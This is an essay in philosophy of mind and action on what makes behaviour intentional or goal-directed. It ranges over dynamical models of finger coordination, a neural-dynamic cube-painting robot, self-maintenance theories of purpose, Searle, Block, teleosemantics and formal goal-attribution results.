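One reason to hold that an intention lasts throughout the action is the problem of wayward, or deviant, causal chains. In Donald Davidson's example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand opens. His belief and desire have caused exactly the movement that would satisfy the desire, but he didn't drop the man intentionally.

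Davidson said that in a real action the mental states must cause the movement "in the right way", and he thought it hopeless to specify what that way is. Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* defends this pessimism. Juarrero is more hopeful, and says that behaviour counts as an action only if the content of the intention constrains it from beginning to end. She measures failures of this constraint with two quantities from information theory, equivocation (information at the source that doesn't reach the behaviour) and noise (information in the behaviour that didn't come from the source).

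The test works well for the climber. Suppose he is equally likely to think of letting go at once, letting go after a count of ten, letting the rope out slowly, or letting go with his left hand first. If he carried out the plan he chose, an onlooker could tell from his movement which of the four it was, gaining two bits of information. If any of these thoughts makes him panic and open both hands, the onlooker can't tell which one it was. Both bits are lost, so the fall of the rope doesn't count as his action. Collier explains that requiring the outcome to contain the information in the cause excludes results that merely follow from an intention.

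A similar proposal is that the movement must be sensitive to the content of the intention. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* discusses counterexamples to this proposal that involve a second agent. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a man's intentions from his brain and decides each time to stimulate his nerves so that he makes the movement he intended. The man's movements are sensitive to the content of his intentions, but many philosophers deny that he is acting.

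Juarrero can't easily reply that control has to stay inside the agent, because she says an open system's control loop runs partly through its environment. A paralysed woman whose implant reads her intentions and stimulates her muscles also seems to be moving her own arm. The obvious difference is that the neurophysiologist, unlike the implant, could decide not to cooperate. But that is a fact about the neurophysiologist's intentions, so a test that relied on it would use the notion it was supposed to explain.

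The view is also hard to apply in practice. Juarrero thinks that only a detailed narrative can explain what a person did, and she admits that apparently intentional behaviour may turn out to have been noise. Nobody can measure the landscape behind a decision to leave a marriage, although researchers have measured one for some simple movements.

### Two fingers

People can easily wag their index fingers in mirror image, both inwards and then both outwards, which is the in-phase pattern. At a moderate speed they can also move both left and then both right, like windscreen wipers, which is the anti-phase pattern. In experiments in the early 1980s, Scott Kelso asked people to start in anti-phase and speed up. At a certain speed their fingers switched to in-phase without their deciding to change. People who started in-phase did not switch, and those who had switched stayed in-phase when they slowed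 down again.

Haken, Kelso and Bunz (1985) described this with a single variable, the relative phase φ, which is 0 when the fingers are in-phase and π when they are in anti-phase:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Here a and b are positive, and b/a falls as the fingers move faster. A small displacement from in-phase shrinks at the rate a + 4b, so that pattern is always stable. One from anti-phase shrinks at the rate 4b − a, so that pattern is stable only while b/a is greater than 1/4. When a and b are both 1, the rates are 5 and 3. If b drops to 0.2 while a stays at 1, a small displacement from anti-phase grows, and the fingers end up in-phase.

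This switch involves no intention to switch. Gregor Schöner and Kelso extended the theory to deliberate changes by treating the intention as an additional pull towards the intended pattern. A simple way to write this is to add −c sin(φ − ψ) to the equation, where ψ is the intended phase and c is the strength of the pull. Switching from anti-phase to in-phase requires c to exceed 4b − a, which is 3 when a and b are 1. Switching from in-phase to anti-phase requires c to exceed 4b + a, which is 5. When c is 6, going from 0.1 radians off anti-phase to 0.1 radians off in-phase takes about 1.1 units of time, and the reverse takes about 2.4.

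Scholz and Kelso (1990) tested this by having people move their fingers rhythmically and switch between anti-phase and in-phase patterns on a signal. Switching from anti-phase to in-phase was faster than the reverse, as the theory predicted. Someone who knew only what the participants wanted could have predicted which pattern they would produce next, but not that switching to anti-phase would take longer. The result supports the idea that an intention acts on the same dynamics that govern the fingers when nobody intends a change.

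This support is not very specific, since any theory in which in-phase is the easier pattern would probably make the same prediction. The model also doesn't explain where the intention comes from. The experimenter tells the participant which pattern to adopt, and the modeller sets ψ to match, but the model leaves out how hearing an instruction produces a pull on the relative phase of two fingers.

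### A robot that paints cubes

Tekülve and Schöner (2024), in *Neural Dynamic Principles for an Intentional Embodied Agent*, modelled more of this process, including how intentions begin and end. The basic element of their model is a unit whose activation u represents the activity of a small group of nerve cells. In its simplest form, the rule is

τ du/dt = −u + h + s + wσ(u)

In this equation τ sets how fast the unit responds, h is a negative resting level, s is the input, and σ(u) is close to 0 when u is below zero and close to 1 when it is above. The last term means that an active unit excites itself with strength w.

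Suppose h is −5 and w is 3, and treat σ as a sharp step. As the input s rises from zero, the unit stays off until s reaches 5, then switches on. It switches off again only when s falls below 2. Between 2 and 5 both states are stable, so a small fluctuation in the input won't change the unit's state. If w is 6, the unit stays on after the input is gone, which gives it a simple form of working memory. Tekülve and Schöner call the loss of stability that switches a unit on the "detection instability".

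Their model also has fields, in which such units form a continuum along a dimension such as colour or position. Nearby points excite each other and distant ones inhibit each other, so activity can form a stable peak. A peak at blue in a colour field stands for blue. In slides on the project, *Toward a DFT architecture of intentional agents*, Schöner also claims that the peak determines what a state is about, while its place in the whole network determines whether it is a belief, a desire or an intention.

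Each intention is paired with a "condition of satisfaction", a term Tekülve and Schöner borrow from Searle. When the robot intends to drive somewhere, the intention sends its condition of satisfaction a prediction of where the robot will end up. This input is too weak to activate the condition of satisfaction alone. When the robot's perceived position matches the prediction, the two inputs together activate it, and it then switches the intention off. If the intended result doesn't come about, a "condition of dissatisfaction" can end the intention instead.

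The robot was a simulated vehicle with an arm and a camera. Its world, also simulated, contained coloured cubes to paint and taller blocks that served as paint buckets. Arbitrary rules determined the colour produced by putting one paint on another, and the robot learned these rules by trying them. It had a fixed desire for a cube of a certain colour.

In one run, a learned belief about colours led the robot to look for yellow paint. It remembered a purple bucket, a purple cube, a yellow cube and a yellow bucket. Only the yellow bucket matched both cues, "yellow" and "tall", so a peak formed at its location. Until the peak formed, another unit had kept the intention to drive switched off. In the painting sequence that Tekülve and Schöner recorded, the robot later failed to recall a cube of the colour it needed and began to explore. It first found a bucket of that colour, which it rejected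 for being too tall, and then found a suitable cube and painted it.

The run shows that continuous equations can produce a sequence of plans, including recovery from failure, without a separate program to decide when each step is over. Each intention was active before its result existed. Some of the robot's components are simplified versions of models that researchers have compared with human behaviour and neural data, but the simulation doesn't show that brains work this way. It is least informative about wanting. Tekülve and Schöner call the robot's goals "entirely trivial and static", because the desired colour was given from the start and nothing in the model could lead the robot to want another.

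### The governor and the missing bucket

The robot's peaks stand for colours and places, but some supporters of dynamical theories thought such representations were unnecessary. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared two ways of keeping a steam engine at a constant speed. A computer could measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction, adjust the valve, and repeat. The Watt governor, which Nagel had used as an example of a system with a goal, does this without any of these steps. Its spinning arms rise as the engine speeds up, which closes the valve. Van Gelder suggested that cognition might be more like the governor than the computer.

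He denied that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. The angle and the speed influence each other continuously, and they correspond in a simple way only when the speed is steady. For example, arms half a metre long settle about 38 degrees from the vertical at 5 radians per second and about 57 degrees at 6. If the speed suddenly jumps from 5 to 6, the arms stay near 38 degrees for a moment, so their angle doesn't match the new speed.

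William Bechtel (1998) replied that the angle does stand for the speed, because the valve has to respond to the speed and can do so only through the arms. On this view, the mismatch just means the arms lag, as a thermometer does when moved from a cold room to a warm one. Theories of mental content differ on whether standing in for something in this way is enough to represent it.

The painting robot is a clearer case of representation. A governor's arms are always connected to the engine they respond to, but the robot drives to a bucket it can't see. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that theories without representation have most difficulty with tasks involving absent things. A peak can also misrepresent. Tekülve and Schöner note that a perceptual state can persist after it has stopped matching the world, and with the numbers above, a unit that switched on at an input of 5 is still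 on at 3. Van Gelder accepted that dynamical systems can contain representations, so the robot isn't a counterexample to a dynamical theory of mind, but it does count against taking the governor as a model for all of cognition.

### Finding an intention or naming one

Even if a peak represents something, "intention" may be only a label for it. The robot would go on painting the same cubes if someone replaced the name of every unit with a number. Tekülve and Schöner offer a test based on time course instead of labels. In their account, an intention switches on, stays on for as long as the task takes, and switches off when the system detects the result.

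An electric kettle passes this test. Its switch has two stable positions, stays on longer when there is more water, and turns off when steam from the boiling water reaches it. Few people think the kettle intends to boil the water. The robot differs because the same desire can lead to different actions, depending on what it has learned about paint and where it remembers seeing a bucket. But this flexibility also makes the intentional stance useful for predicting the robot, so the reason for calling its peaks intentions is largely the one Dennett would give. Searle, who supplied the terms, denied that running a program is enough to have such states.

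One could also accept this account of the agent's dynamics without keeping the vocabulary of intention. *It's Hard Work Being No One* ties meaning to self-sustaining dynamics, but argues that science may have to replace terms such as "action" and "consciousness". It places intention in a conceptual framework that it says can't account for the causal regularities cognitive scientists have found.

Nobody designed the human brain, though, so finding such a state there would be a discovery. Suppose researchers found a pattern of activity that began before a movement, survived distractions, and ended when the person perceived a particular result. Suppose also that altering the pattern changed which result ended it. The researchers would then have evidence of what the person intended without having to interpret her behaviour as a whole. Dennett thought there might be no fact that decides between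 Brown's and Jones's accounts of Ella. If people's intentions take this form, the state of Ella's brain could show that one account was wrong, even if both had predicted her behaviour equally well until then.

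## The view that reaching an end state is not enough

Many philosophers and biologists think a system has purposes of its own only if its activity helps to keep it in existence. If the switch on an electric kettle sticks and the element burns out, the owner has to buy another kettle, but nothing has gone badly for the kettle itself. They think this is why a kettle has no goals, however reliably it boils water and switches itself off. Other philosophers think the kettle lacks a goal because none of its states is about boiling water. Both groups can accept that goal-directed systems often settle into attractors, but they deny that settling into one is enough to make a system goal-directed.

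### Purposes and self-maintenance

The philosophers of biology Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich hold that a system has purposes when the effects of its activity help maintain the conditions of its own existence. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, quotes their slogan that "biological systems are what they do". A heart pumps blood, the blood feeds the heart's own muscle, and the muscle keeps pumping. What the heart does can therefore explain why an animal still has a working heart.

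This loop also provides a standard of success. The liver, the lungs and the brain all depend on the heart to move a certain amount of blood, so a heart that moves too little is failing, whatever any observer wants. If this is right, it explains why a plant has interests, which Bedau's appeal to value did not.

A candle flame is a difficult case because its heat melts wax and draws in air, both of which keep it burning. Mossio and Alvaro Moreno deal with such cases by also requiring what they call closure, in which many constraints help maintain one another and none could last alone, as in an organism. By "constraint" they mean a structure that channels a flow of energy or matter, as an artery channels blood. A simple self-organizing pattern such as a flame maintains itself only in a minimal sense.

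García-Valdecasas doubts that mutual dependence is enough. Suppose molecule A speeds up the production of B, B speeds up the production of C, and C speeds up the production of A. The reaction keeps itself going, but he thinks it benefits nobody, because the new A molecules are different from the old ones and "the set" is just a name for the collection. He uses this example against autopoiesis, an older theory that defined living things as networks that produce their own components, but the three catalysts seem to meet Moreno and Mossio's condition too. He objects that closure doesn't identify whom the system benefits. But a beneficiary has to be able to do well or badly, and Mossio and Bich were trying to explain how anything can do well or badly, so they can't assume a beneficiary from the start.

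### Running down and starting again

Deacon and García-Valdecasas look for the beneficiary in thermodynamics. Sugar dissolves in tea until the concentration is the same everywhere, and frozen food left on a table warms until it matches the temperature of the room. They call such processes terminal because each runs until no further change in that direction is possible. A process is target-directed if it does work to bring about a state that things would not otherwise have settled into. Lifting a cup from the floor to a shelf is target-directed, and so is putting on a coat to slow the loss of heat.

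They classify convection cells as terminal too, even though these are far from equilibrium, because such patterns help to use up the energy difference that creates them. Two catalysts that each help to form the other show how a process can exhaust its own supply. Let x be the total amount of both catalysts and s the amount of raw material. In a well-stirred dish,

dx/dt = kxs and ds/dt = −kxs

The sum x + s never changes, so the catalysts increase until they have used up the raw material. If the dish starts with 1 unit of catalyst and 99 of raw material, and k is 0.01, about half the raw material is gone after 4.6 units of time, and less than half a unit is left after 10.

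Suppose the reaction also produces a molecule that assembles itself into closed shells, as the proteins of a virus do. Shells will tend to form where the reaction is fastest, so they are likely to enclose some catalysts, which cuts them off from the raw material and stops them from drifting apart. If this happens while plenty of raw material remains outside, the reaction starts again when something breaks a shell, and builds one or more new shells. Deacon and García-Valdecasas call this hypothetical structure an autogen, and regard it as a minimal example of a system that acts on its own behalf. Each of its two processes keeps the other from running to exhaustion, and together they preserve the ability to start again.

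A sealed autogen does no work, so it seems to fail Heylighen's test for a goal, which requires a continuing flow of energy. In that respect it resembles a marble at rest in a bowl. But the autogen can rebuild its shell from raw materials, much as a dry seed, which is almost as inactive, can rebuild the kind of plant that made it. A marble returns to the bottom of a bowl that it did not make.

The appeal to thermodynamics is less convincing. Deacon and García-Valdecasas assume that self-organizing processes maximise entropy production, which the experiments with metal beads don't establish. Their argument doesn't need this assumption, because a fire uses up its fuel however fast it burns. But living things use up their supplies too, and a herd of goats can strip a hillside bare. The contrast between a flame and an organism therefore has to rest on the organism's ability to repair itself and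 to hold back some of its activity.

### How an agent can miss its goal

Barandiaran and Rama share Bedau's concern that simply identifying goals with attractors leaves no room for malfunction, but they still want to use attractors. They propose that a goal is a transient attractor, which draws behaviour towards it only until the agent gets there. They picture a ball on an elastic sheet. The ball's path depends on the sheet's shape, which changes as the ball moves.

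Transient attractors are easy to build. In the double well, one can apply a push of 0.5 until x rises to 1, then a push of −0.5 until x falls to −1, and repeat. The system moves back and forth between the two ends indefinitely, and each end attracts it only until it arrives. Few people would say that this system has two goals, so a goal has to be more than a transient attractor.

Barandiaran and Rama add that an agent's goals form a network in which some serve others. In their example, someone at a party wants ginger ale in a favourite glass. He finds none in the fridge or the pantry, so he tries a shop and then a café. If neither had any, he would have to find another way to enjoy the party. The goal at the top of the network is to maintain the agent's whole web of habits, which practice strengthens. They say a habit that maintained only itself would be more like a parasite than a subject.

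On this view, the test for a goal includes what an agent would do after succeeding or failing. A man who finds a 50-euro note on the pavement was not walking there to find it. A broken washing machine that keeps repeating its cycle isn't trying again, because the result of one cycle doesn't affect the next. A robot that stops when its task is complete may simply have run out of instructions.

They apply this test to a mistake infants make between about 8 and 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy at place A at least three times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A again. More trials at A make the mistake more likely, and letting infants stand instead of sit for the B trials makes it less likely.

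The infant's hand ends up at A, but the infant is almost certainly trying to get the toy. Barandiaran and Rama explain the mistake as a conflict between two attractors, one produced by the memory of past movements to A and the other by the fading memory of the toy at B. They also cite evidence that infants look more at the people around them just after a failed search, as if surprised. But their test depends heavily on what infants do next, and they found almost no published evidence on this. They rely on experimenters who told them that some infants then search at B right away.

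They do not conclude that the infant has an intention in the full sense. They think an agent must be able to reshape its own network of goals to have one, for example by committing to one goal and setting others aside.

The toy seems to have little to do with self-maintenance. Failing to find it need not threaten the infant's survival or, as far as anyone can tell, the infant's habits. Suicide is a more serious problem, because if Ella plans to kill herself, she has a goal, and reaching it will end every process that maintains her. Barandiaran and Rama could reply that people also maintain identities, such as being a parent or a teacher, and some people do die for one. But Ella may want to be rid of every identity she has. A more defensible claim is that only self-maintaining beings can have goals, although some of their goals don't serve their maintenance. This allows for Ella's goal, but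 her self-maintenance no longer explains what that goal is.

### A bacterium, a vacuum cleaner and a patient

These theories give a better account of a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Swimming feeds it, and the food lets it rebuild the filaments it swims with, so Mossio and Bich can say that the swimming has a purpose. Deacon and García-Valdecasas can name the bacterium as the beneficiary. Barandiaran and Rama would presumably grant it biological functions but not the kind of behavioural goal they describe, which depends on a nervous system and a web of habits.

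In the 1960s, the biochemist Julius Adler found that bacteria also swim towards some chemicals they can't digest. If a goal is an attractor, bacteria that gather around such a chemical have reached their goal. But it seems better to say that they swim in order to feed and have failed, because they have used energy to get there and found nothing to eat.

A robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charger also helps to keep itself running. But it doesn't make or repair its wheels, motor or chips, so these theorists would trace its purposes to its designer and owner. Barandiaran and Rama allow that a machine can be goal-directed in this derived sense. A robot that continually rebuilt its own parts, and would fall apart if it stopped doing so, might meet Mossio and Bich's condition.

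Dependence on others can't disqualify a system either. A patient in intensive care relies on a ventilator, a drip and a team of nurses, but still has a great deal at stake. Mossio and Bich can point out that her cells are still rebuilding themselves and one another, whereas the vacuum cleaner's motor only wears out.

A language model is harder to classify. A company may keep running a particular model because it does its job well enough for customers to pay for it. This fits a formula that García-Valdecasas quotes from Moreno and Mossio, on which one can explain why a system exists by citing what it does. But a kettle fits it too, since people keep a kettle in the kitchen because it boils water. To exclude both, Moreno and Mossio need to require that the system itself produce the conditions it depends on, and not merely get someone else to provide them. A baby's crying is then a difficult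 case, because it helps the baby only by bringing an adult. They can reply that the baby's body also does much to maintain itself, but then the purpose comes from the organism rather than from the crying.

Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, argues that people attribute agency to language models because, throughout human evolution, anything that could hold a fluent conversation was a living body that had to keep itself alive. Puppets and letters were only partial exceptions, since a person worked the puppet or wrote the letter. Macrine predicts that people will go on responding to a fluent system as an agent even when they believe it has no mind. Macrine's account would help explain these attributions, but it wouldn't show that they are mistaken, because an ability that only living bodies have had may not require a living body. For most of history only living bodies could do long division,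 and now machines can do it too.

Others accept that artificial systems are agents, but on a less demanding definition of agency. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, points out that the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines the field as the study of agents that perceive and act, without first arguing that artificial systems can act. To support the possibility that they can, Wong cites Tyler Burge's view that even some single-celled organisms act, because the whole organism coordinates its movements. If acting doesn't require reasons or understanding, a machine's lack of them doesn't prove that it can't act. Some philosophers object that machines act only on behalf of people. Wong replies that they would still be acting, as a solicitor does when buying a house for a client. This is a reasonable defence of artificial agency, but it doesn't settle whether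 a machine has goals of its own.

### States that are about something

John Searle thought that no machine knows anything merely because it runs the right program, and he based this on a distinction between three kinds of remark. "I am thirsty" reports a real desire. The French sentence "J'ai soif" is about thirst because people use it that way. "My lawn is thirsty" means only that the lawn behaves in some ways as if it had a desire. Searle called these intrinsic, derived and as-if intentionality. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality* explains that he grounded the meaning of words in the intrinsic intentionality of the mind or brain, which he considered biologically more basic.

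Searle argued that anyone who treats as-if intentionality as real will find minds everywhere, since even water flows downhill as if it were looking for the easiest route. Dennett can answer, as he did about the lectern, that the intentional stance hardly helps us predict water. But this shows only that the stance is more useful for predicting people than for predicting water, whereas Searle wanted to know what makes its descriptions true of people.

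In his best-known argument, Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and the man uses the rules to write answers that a native speaker would accept. Searle concluded that following a program doesn't produce understanding, because the man follows one without understanding Chinese. Critics replied that the man together with his book might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the whole book and still not know what any of the symbols meant. But Searle never said which of the brain's powers produce intrinsic intentionality, so nobody can use his distinction to test an unfamiliar machine.

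In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could match in everything they do and everything they would do in other circumstances, without both being intelligent. His argument doesn't rely on any special power of brains. His example is a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have written out in advance the sensible conversations that could fit into that time. Whenever the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line.

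Someone could predict this machine's behaviour very well by taking the intentional stance towards it. If it had claimed to dislike cricket, they could predict that it would turn down an imaginary ticket to a match. Yet Block concluded that the only intelligence involved was the programmers'. In *True Believers*, Dennett held that being reliably predictable in this way is enough to make a system a believer, so the machine seems to be a clear counterexample.

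Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but denies that its inner processes are the reason. Ben-Yami thinks the reason is how it uses language. It gives only the answers its programmers supplied, like a suitor who recites poetry that a friend is whispering to him. But a listener who heard only the poetry couldn't tell that someone was whispering. Ben-Yami therefore seems to count the source of the words as part of the behaviour, which is close to Block's position.

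A better reply from Dennett's supporters is that nobody could build the machine. If the judge could choose from only ten remarks at each of a hundred turns, the programmers would have to prepare for 10 to the power 100 conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10 to the power 80 atoms. Any real system that converses this well must therefore compute most of its replies instead of retrieving stored ones. This applies to language models too, because they have far too few weights to store an answer to every possible text. Successful prediction can therefore be good evidence that a system isn't merely looking up answers, but it is only evidence, and Block's point was that the processing itself matters.

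### What a state was selected to do

Neither Searle nor Block explains what makes a state about one thing and not another. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Karen Neander look for the answer in the state's history, an approach called teleosemantics. A frog flicks its tongue at small dark things that move across its view. The brain state that triggers the flick helped the frog's ancestors survive because it often led to food. On Millikan's account, the state therefore means something like "food there", and a frog that swallows a lead pellet has made a mistake. The account allows for error without requiring the frog to reach its goal reliably, because a state can have the function of finding food even if it usually fails.

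We can't always tell from a state's history of selection exactly what the state is about. Neander thought that the frog's state is about small, dark, moving things. If so, the frog was right about the pellet, and its mistake, if it made one, was to swallow it. Donald Davidson imagined a harder case, in which lightning strikes a swamp and assembles an exact copy of him. The copy walks to his house and greets his friends. Teleosemantics implies that the copy has no beliefs, at least at first, because it has no history of selection. Yet we could predict its behaviour from the intentional stance as well as we could have predicted Davidson's. Barandiaran and Rama's theory avoids this result because it bases goals on how a body is organised now, not on its ancestry.

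Whether a trained neural network has selected functions depends on what counts as selection. For example, a network with a single weight w might multiply its input by w. To train it to double numbers, an optimiser repeatedly moves w down the slope of the squared error until w is 2. If a fault later changes w to 3, we can't tell from the network's present workings that its answers are wrong, but we can tell from its history, because training settled on 2 as the value that doubled the inputs. If someone had mislabelled the training examples so that every answer was three times the input, w would have settled at 3, and training would have shaped the network to triple numbers. So training could give a network functions that its designer didn't want.

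A strict defender of selection could object that no variants competed, because the optimiser calculated which way to move the weight instead of trying many networks and discarding the worse ones. This objection doesn't apply to Beer's circle-catching agent, whose nervous system was shaped by a genetic algorithm. Reinforcement learning for language models is an intermediate case, because the model produces several answers and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. Barandiaran and Rama note that some defenders of teleosemantics already accept other levels of selection or several sources of function. On a broad enough version of teleosemantics, trained networks probably have functions.

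It is less clear what the machines' states would be about. If training kept a state because it helped to predict the next word, the state might be about words rather than the shop that closes at six. If training rewarded answers that human raters liked, the state's function might be to produce answers that please raters, whether or not the answers are true. The same uncertainty arises about the frog, so it isn't a special reason to deny that machines have content.

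### Is there a further fact?

According to Searle, Block and defenders of teleosemantics, someone could predict everything a system would do in every possible situation and still not know whether it had beliefs. For Searle, the answer depends on the system's intrinsic intentionality, for Block on its inner processing, and for defenders of teleosemantics on its history. Dennett denied that there is any deeper fact of this kind.

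In *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett argued for this by describing an American drinks machine that goes into a state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter. A metal slug of the right size and weight also puts it into Q, and people call this a mistake because the machine is there to accept quarters. If someone ships the machine to Panama, the local quarter-balboa will also put it into Q. If its new owner chose it for that reason, Q now stands for a quarter-balboa and accepting an American quarter is a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

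Most people will agree that what Q means depends on what people use the machine for. Dennett argued that human beliefs don't have a more secure kind of meaning. Imagine a man who wants to live to see the twenty-fifth century and has himself frozen inside a robot. For hundreds of years the robot will have to find energy, avoid danger and deal with other machines, so its designers must let it make its own plans. Some of those plans may conflict with the man's wishes. If artefacts have only derived intentionality, all of the robot's intentionality derives from the man's purposes. Natural selection likewise built human bodies as what the biologist Richard Dawkins called survival machines for genes. Dennett concluded that if the robot's intentionality is derived, human intentionality is derived too.

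Searle can reply that genes have no purposes to pass on. An engineer may mean something by a robot's states, but our states can't have got their meaning from a designer, because nobody meant anything by them. This is a fair objection to Dennett's comparison, but it also implies that intentionality arose from a process without intentions, which leaves it unclear why training could never produce it in a machine.

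Dennett's argument is weaker against Block. Whether a machine looks up its answers is a physical fact that engineers could establish by opening it, and that fact doesn't depend on who built the machine or why. Dennett could accept the fact but deny that it is relevant to what the machine believes. The remaining disagreement would be about what "believes" refers to, and correct predictions of the machine's behaviour can't resolve it.

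In practice nobody can predict everything a system would do, because people see only a few of its runs and have to guess the rest. An observer who knows how a system produces its behaviour, what shaped it and what it needs to keep going will often guess better in a situation nobody has tried. For example, someone who has chatted with Block's machine for 59 minutes could probably better predict what it will say in the sixty-first by examining how it works inside.

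## Whether every system can be given a goal

An observer who had a complete list of what Block's machine would reply to every possible series of remarks could look for a goal that makes all those replies sensible. But if every possible machine has some goal that fits it, she learns nothing about this machine by finding one. The lectern, with its supposed desire to stay where it is, would then be an ordinary case rather than an exception.

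McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, examine whether every system that moves in steps can be given a goal. At each step the system produces one of a finite number of outputs and receives one of a finite number of inputs. Its next output may depend on chance and on all earlier inputs and outputs. A policy gives the probability of each output after every possible history, without describing what is inside the system.

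To give the system a goal, a theorist invents an environment that takes in the system's outputs and sends back inputs. At each step, the environment may also produce a success signal, which the system can't observe. The environment doesn't have to resemble the system's real surroundings, because it represents what the system supposedly believes about the world. It also represents what the system supposedly wants, which is for success to happen at least once.

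Let S(π, ε) be the probability that policy π succeeds at least once in environment ε. Attributing ε to the system is permissible if

S(π′, ε) ≤ S(π, ε) for every policy π′

In other words, a perfectly rational agent with those beliefs and that goal could do no better than the system does.

### A device that never varies, and a coin

Every policy has at least one permissible attribution. In what McGregor and colleagues call the doom environment, every policy has zero probability of success, so all policies are equally good and therefore optimal. This means any system can be described as rationally pursuing a goal it cannot achieve.

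A goal attribution that fits all policies equally well predicts nothing about what a system will do. A more informative attribution would make the system's policy better than all the others. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor et al., 2025) proves that such an attribution exists for a policy exactly when that policy is deterministic.

Suppose a device outputs A at every step, whatever it receives. The proof constructs an environment for this device. At each step, there is a 3/4 chance of success if every earlier output was A. After a single B, the environment permanently becomes the doom environment. The constant device is certain to succeed eventually, because its chance of failing n times in a row is (1/4)ⁿ. A device that outputs B at the first step gets only one chance, so it succeeds with probability 3/4. A device that first outputs B at the third step gets three chances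 and succeeds with probability 63/64. Any policy that might ever output B has some chance of never succeeding, so only the constant device is optimal. The same construction works for any deterministic policy, however complicated.

A fair coin, however, is never the only optimal policy in any environment. Its chance of success is the average of the chances of two other policies, one that starts with heads and then tosses the coin, and one that starts with tails and then tosses it. If those chances differ, the better policy beats the coin, and if they are equal, both policies tie with it.

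A theorist can give the coin a goal for which only its behaviour is optimal, by also assuming that it has no memory. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle from game theory about an absent-minded driver on a motorway with endless identical exits. He wants to leave at the second exit but can't remember whether he has passed any. If he carries on with probability p at each exit, he succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is 1/2. A driver with a memory would succeed every time, but for a driver without one, the only optimal policy is to toss a fair coin at each exit. The coin therefore behaves exactly as an optimal forgetful driver would, though nobody would conclude that it wants to leave a motorway.

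McGregor and colleagues see these results as a challenge to any attempt to recognise agents by a special feature of their behaviour. Without limits on memory, a system only has to be deterministic to have a uniquely fitting goal, and a lump of granite is deterministic. But the environment that singles out the constant device is defined so that only the device's existing behaviour succeeds. One could similarly explain why a clerk stamps every form by saying he believes that doing anything else would ruin him. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such attributions are rarely useful, and they acknowledge that their framework can't yet rank better attributions above worse ones.

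### Acting as if one had not yet succeeded

McGregor and colleagues show that the theorist doesn't have to replace an attribution after every step. An attribution that had to be replaced that often would be of little use. If a policy is optimal for an environment, then after each step the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The theorist updates the environment by Bayes' theorem, conditioning on the system's latest input and output and on the assumption that success has not yet happened, even though the system doesn't know whether it has.

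For example, suppose the first step succeeds with probability 0.9 and leads to situation X, and otherwise leads to situation Y. The system can't tell which situation it is in. Output A would bring a second success in X, and output B would bring a first success in Y. The system is probably in X, but a second success has no value, so choosing A leaves its overall chance of success at 0.9, while choosing B raises it to 1. An optimal system therefore chooses B, as if it were certain of being in Y. Similarly, someone might go back to lock a door she has probably already locked, because the trip matters only if the door is unlocked.

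An observer who sees the system choose B can't tell whether it is convinced it is in Y, or thinks it is probably in X but cares only about succeeding once. The theorist can also rewrite any environment so that success happens at most once, and then ordinary Bayesian updating is enough. So even if everyone agrees on what rationality requires, an observer may not be able to infer what a system believes from its behaviour.

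The absent-minded driver shows how a goal attributed to a system with limited memory can stop fitting it. At the start, the goal perfectly fits a driver who flips a coin at each exit. Once he has passed the first exit, the best policy is to leave at the next one, which he could do without a memory by always leaving. The coin still makes him leave only half the time, so the goal no longer fits his behaviour.

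### From steps to continuous flows

Fluids and nervous systems change continuously, and McGregor and colleagues leave continuous time to future work. Their first result is easy to extend, however. For the double well, consider

J = ∫ (dx/dt − x + x³)² dt

J is never negative. Among smooth paths from a given start, it is zero only for the path that obeys the double well's equation. So the double well always minimises J, and one can write a similar quantity for any other smooth rule. This goal is only to follow the system's own equation, so it is as empty as the constant device's.

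The link with determinism is harder to extend because a coarse description of a deterministic system, like List's agential states, can be compatible with more than one future. Suppose an observer records only whether x is above or below zero. If she knows exactly where x starts, her record is deterministic and some environment singles it out. But if she knows only that x started very close to zero, with equal chances of being on either side, the first entry is as random as a coin toss, and no environment singles out her record.

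### Looking for beliefs inside the machine

We can make the test stricter by looking at how the system works. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, do this for machines whose internal states are known. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent tries to earn rewards in a world whose state it can't observe directly. The theorist imagines such a world and assigns a belief about it to each of the machine's internal states. When an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the new belief must be the one Bayes' theorem gives. The machine's output must also be the best action for an agent with that belief.

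Biehl and Virgo use a decision problem that Edward Sondik had already solved to show that a machine can pass this test. The machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the imagined world is in state 1 rather than state 2. The machine outputs 1 if m is below 0.1188, and otherwise outputs 2. Suppose m is 0. The machine outputs 1, which leaves the world equally likely to be in either state. It then receives an input that has a probability of 1/5 in state 1 and 3/5 in state 2. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of state 1 is now 1/4, and the machine's rule also changes m from 0 to 1/4.

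A fair coin fails the test, which allows only one output for each belief. The coin can land heads or tails after the same input, and since the input is the only evidence, Bayes' theorem requires the same belief in both cases.

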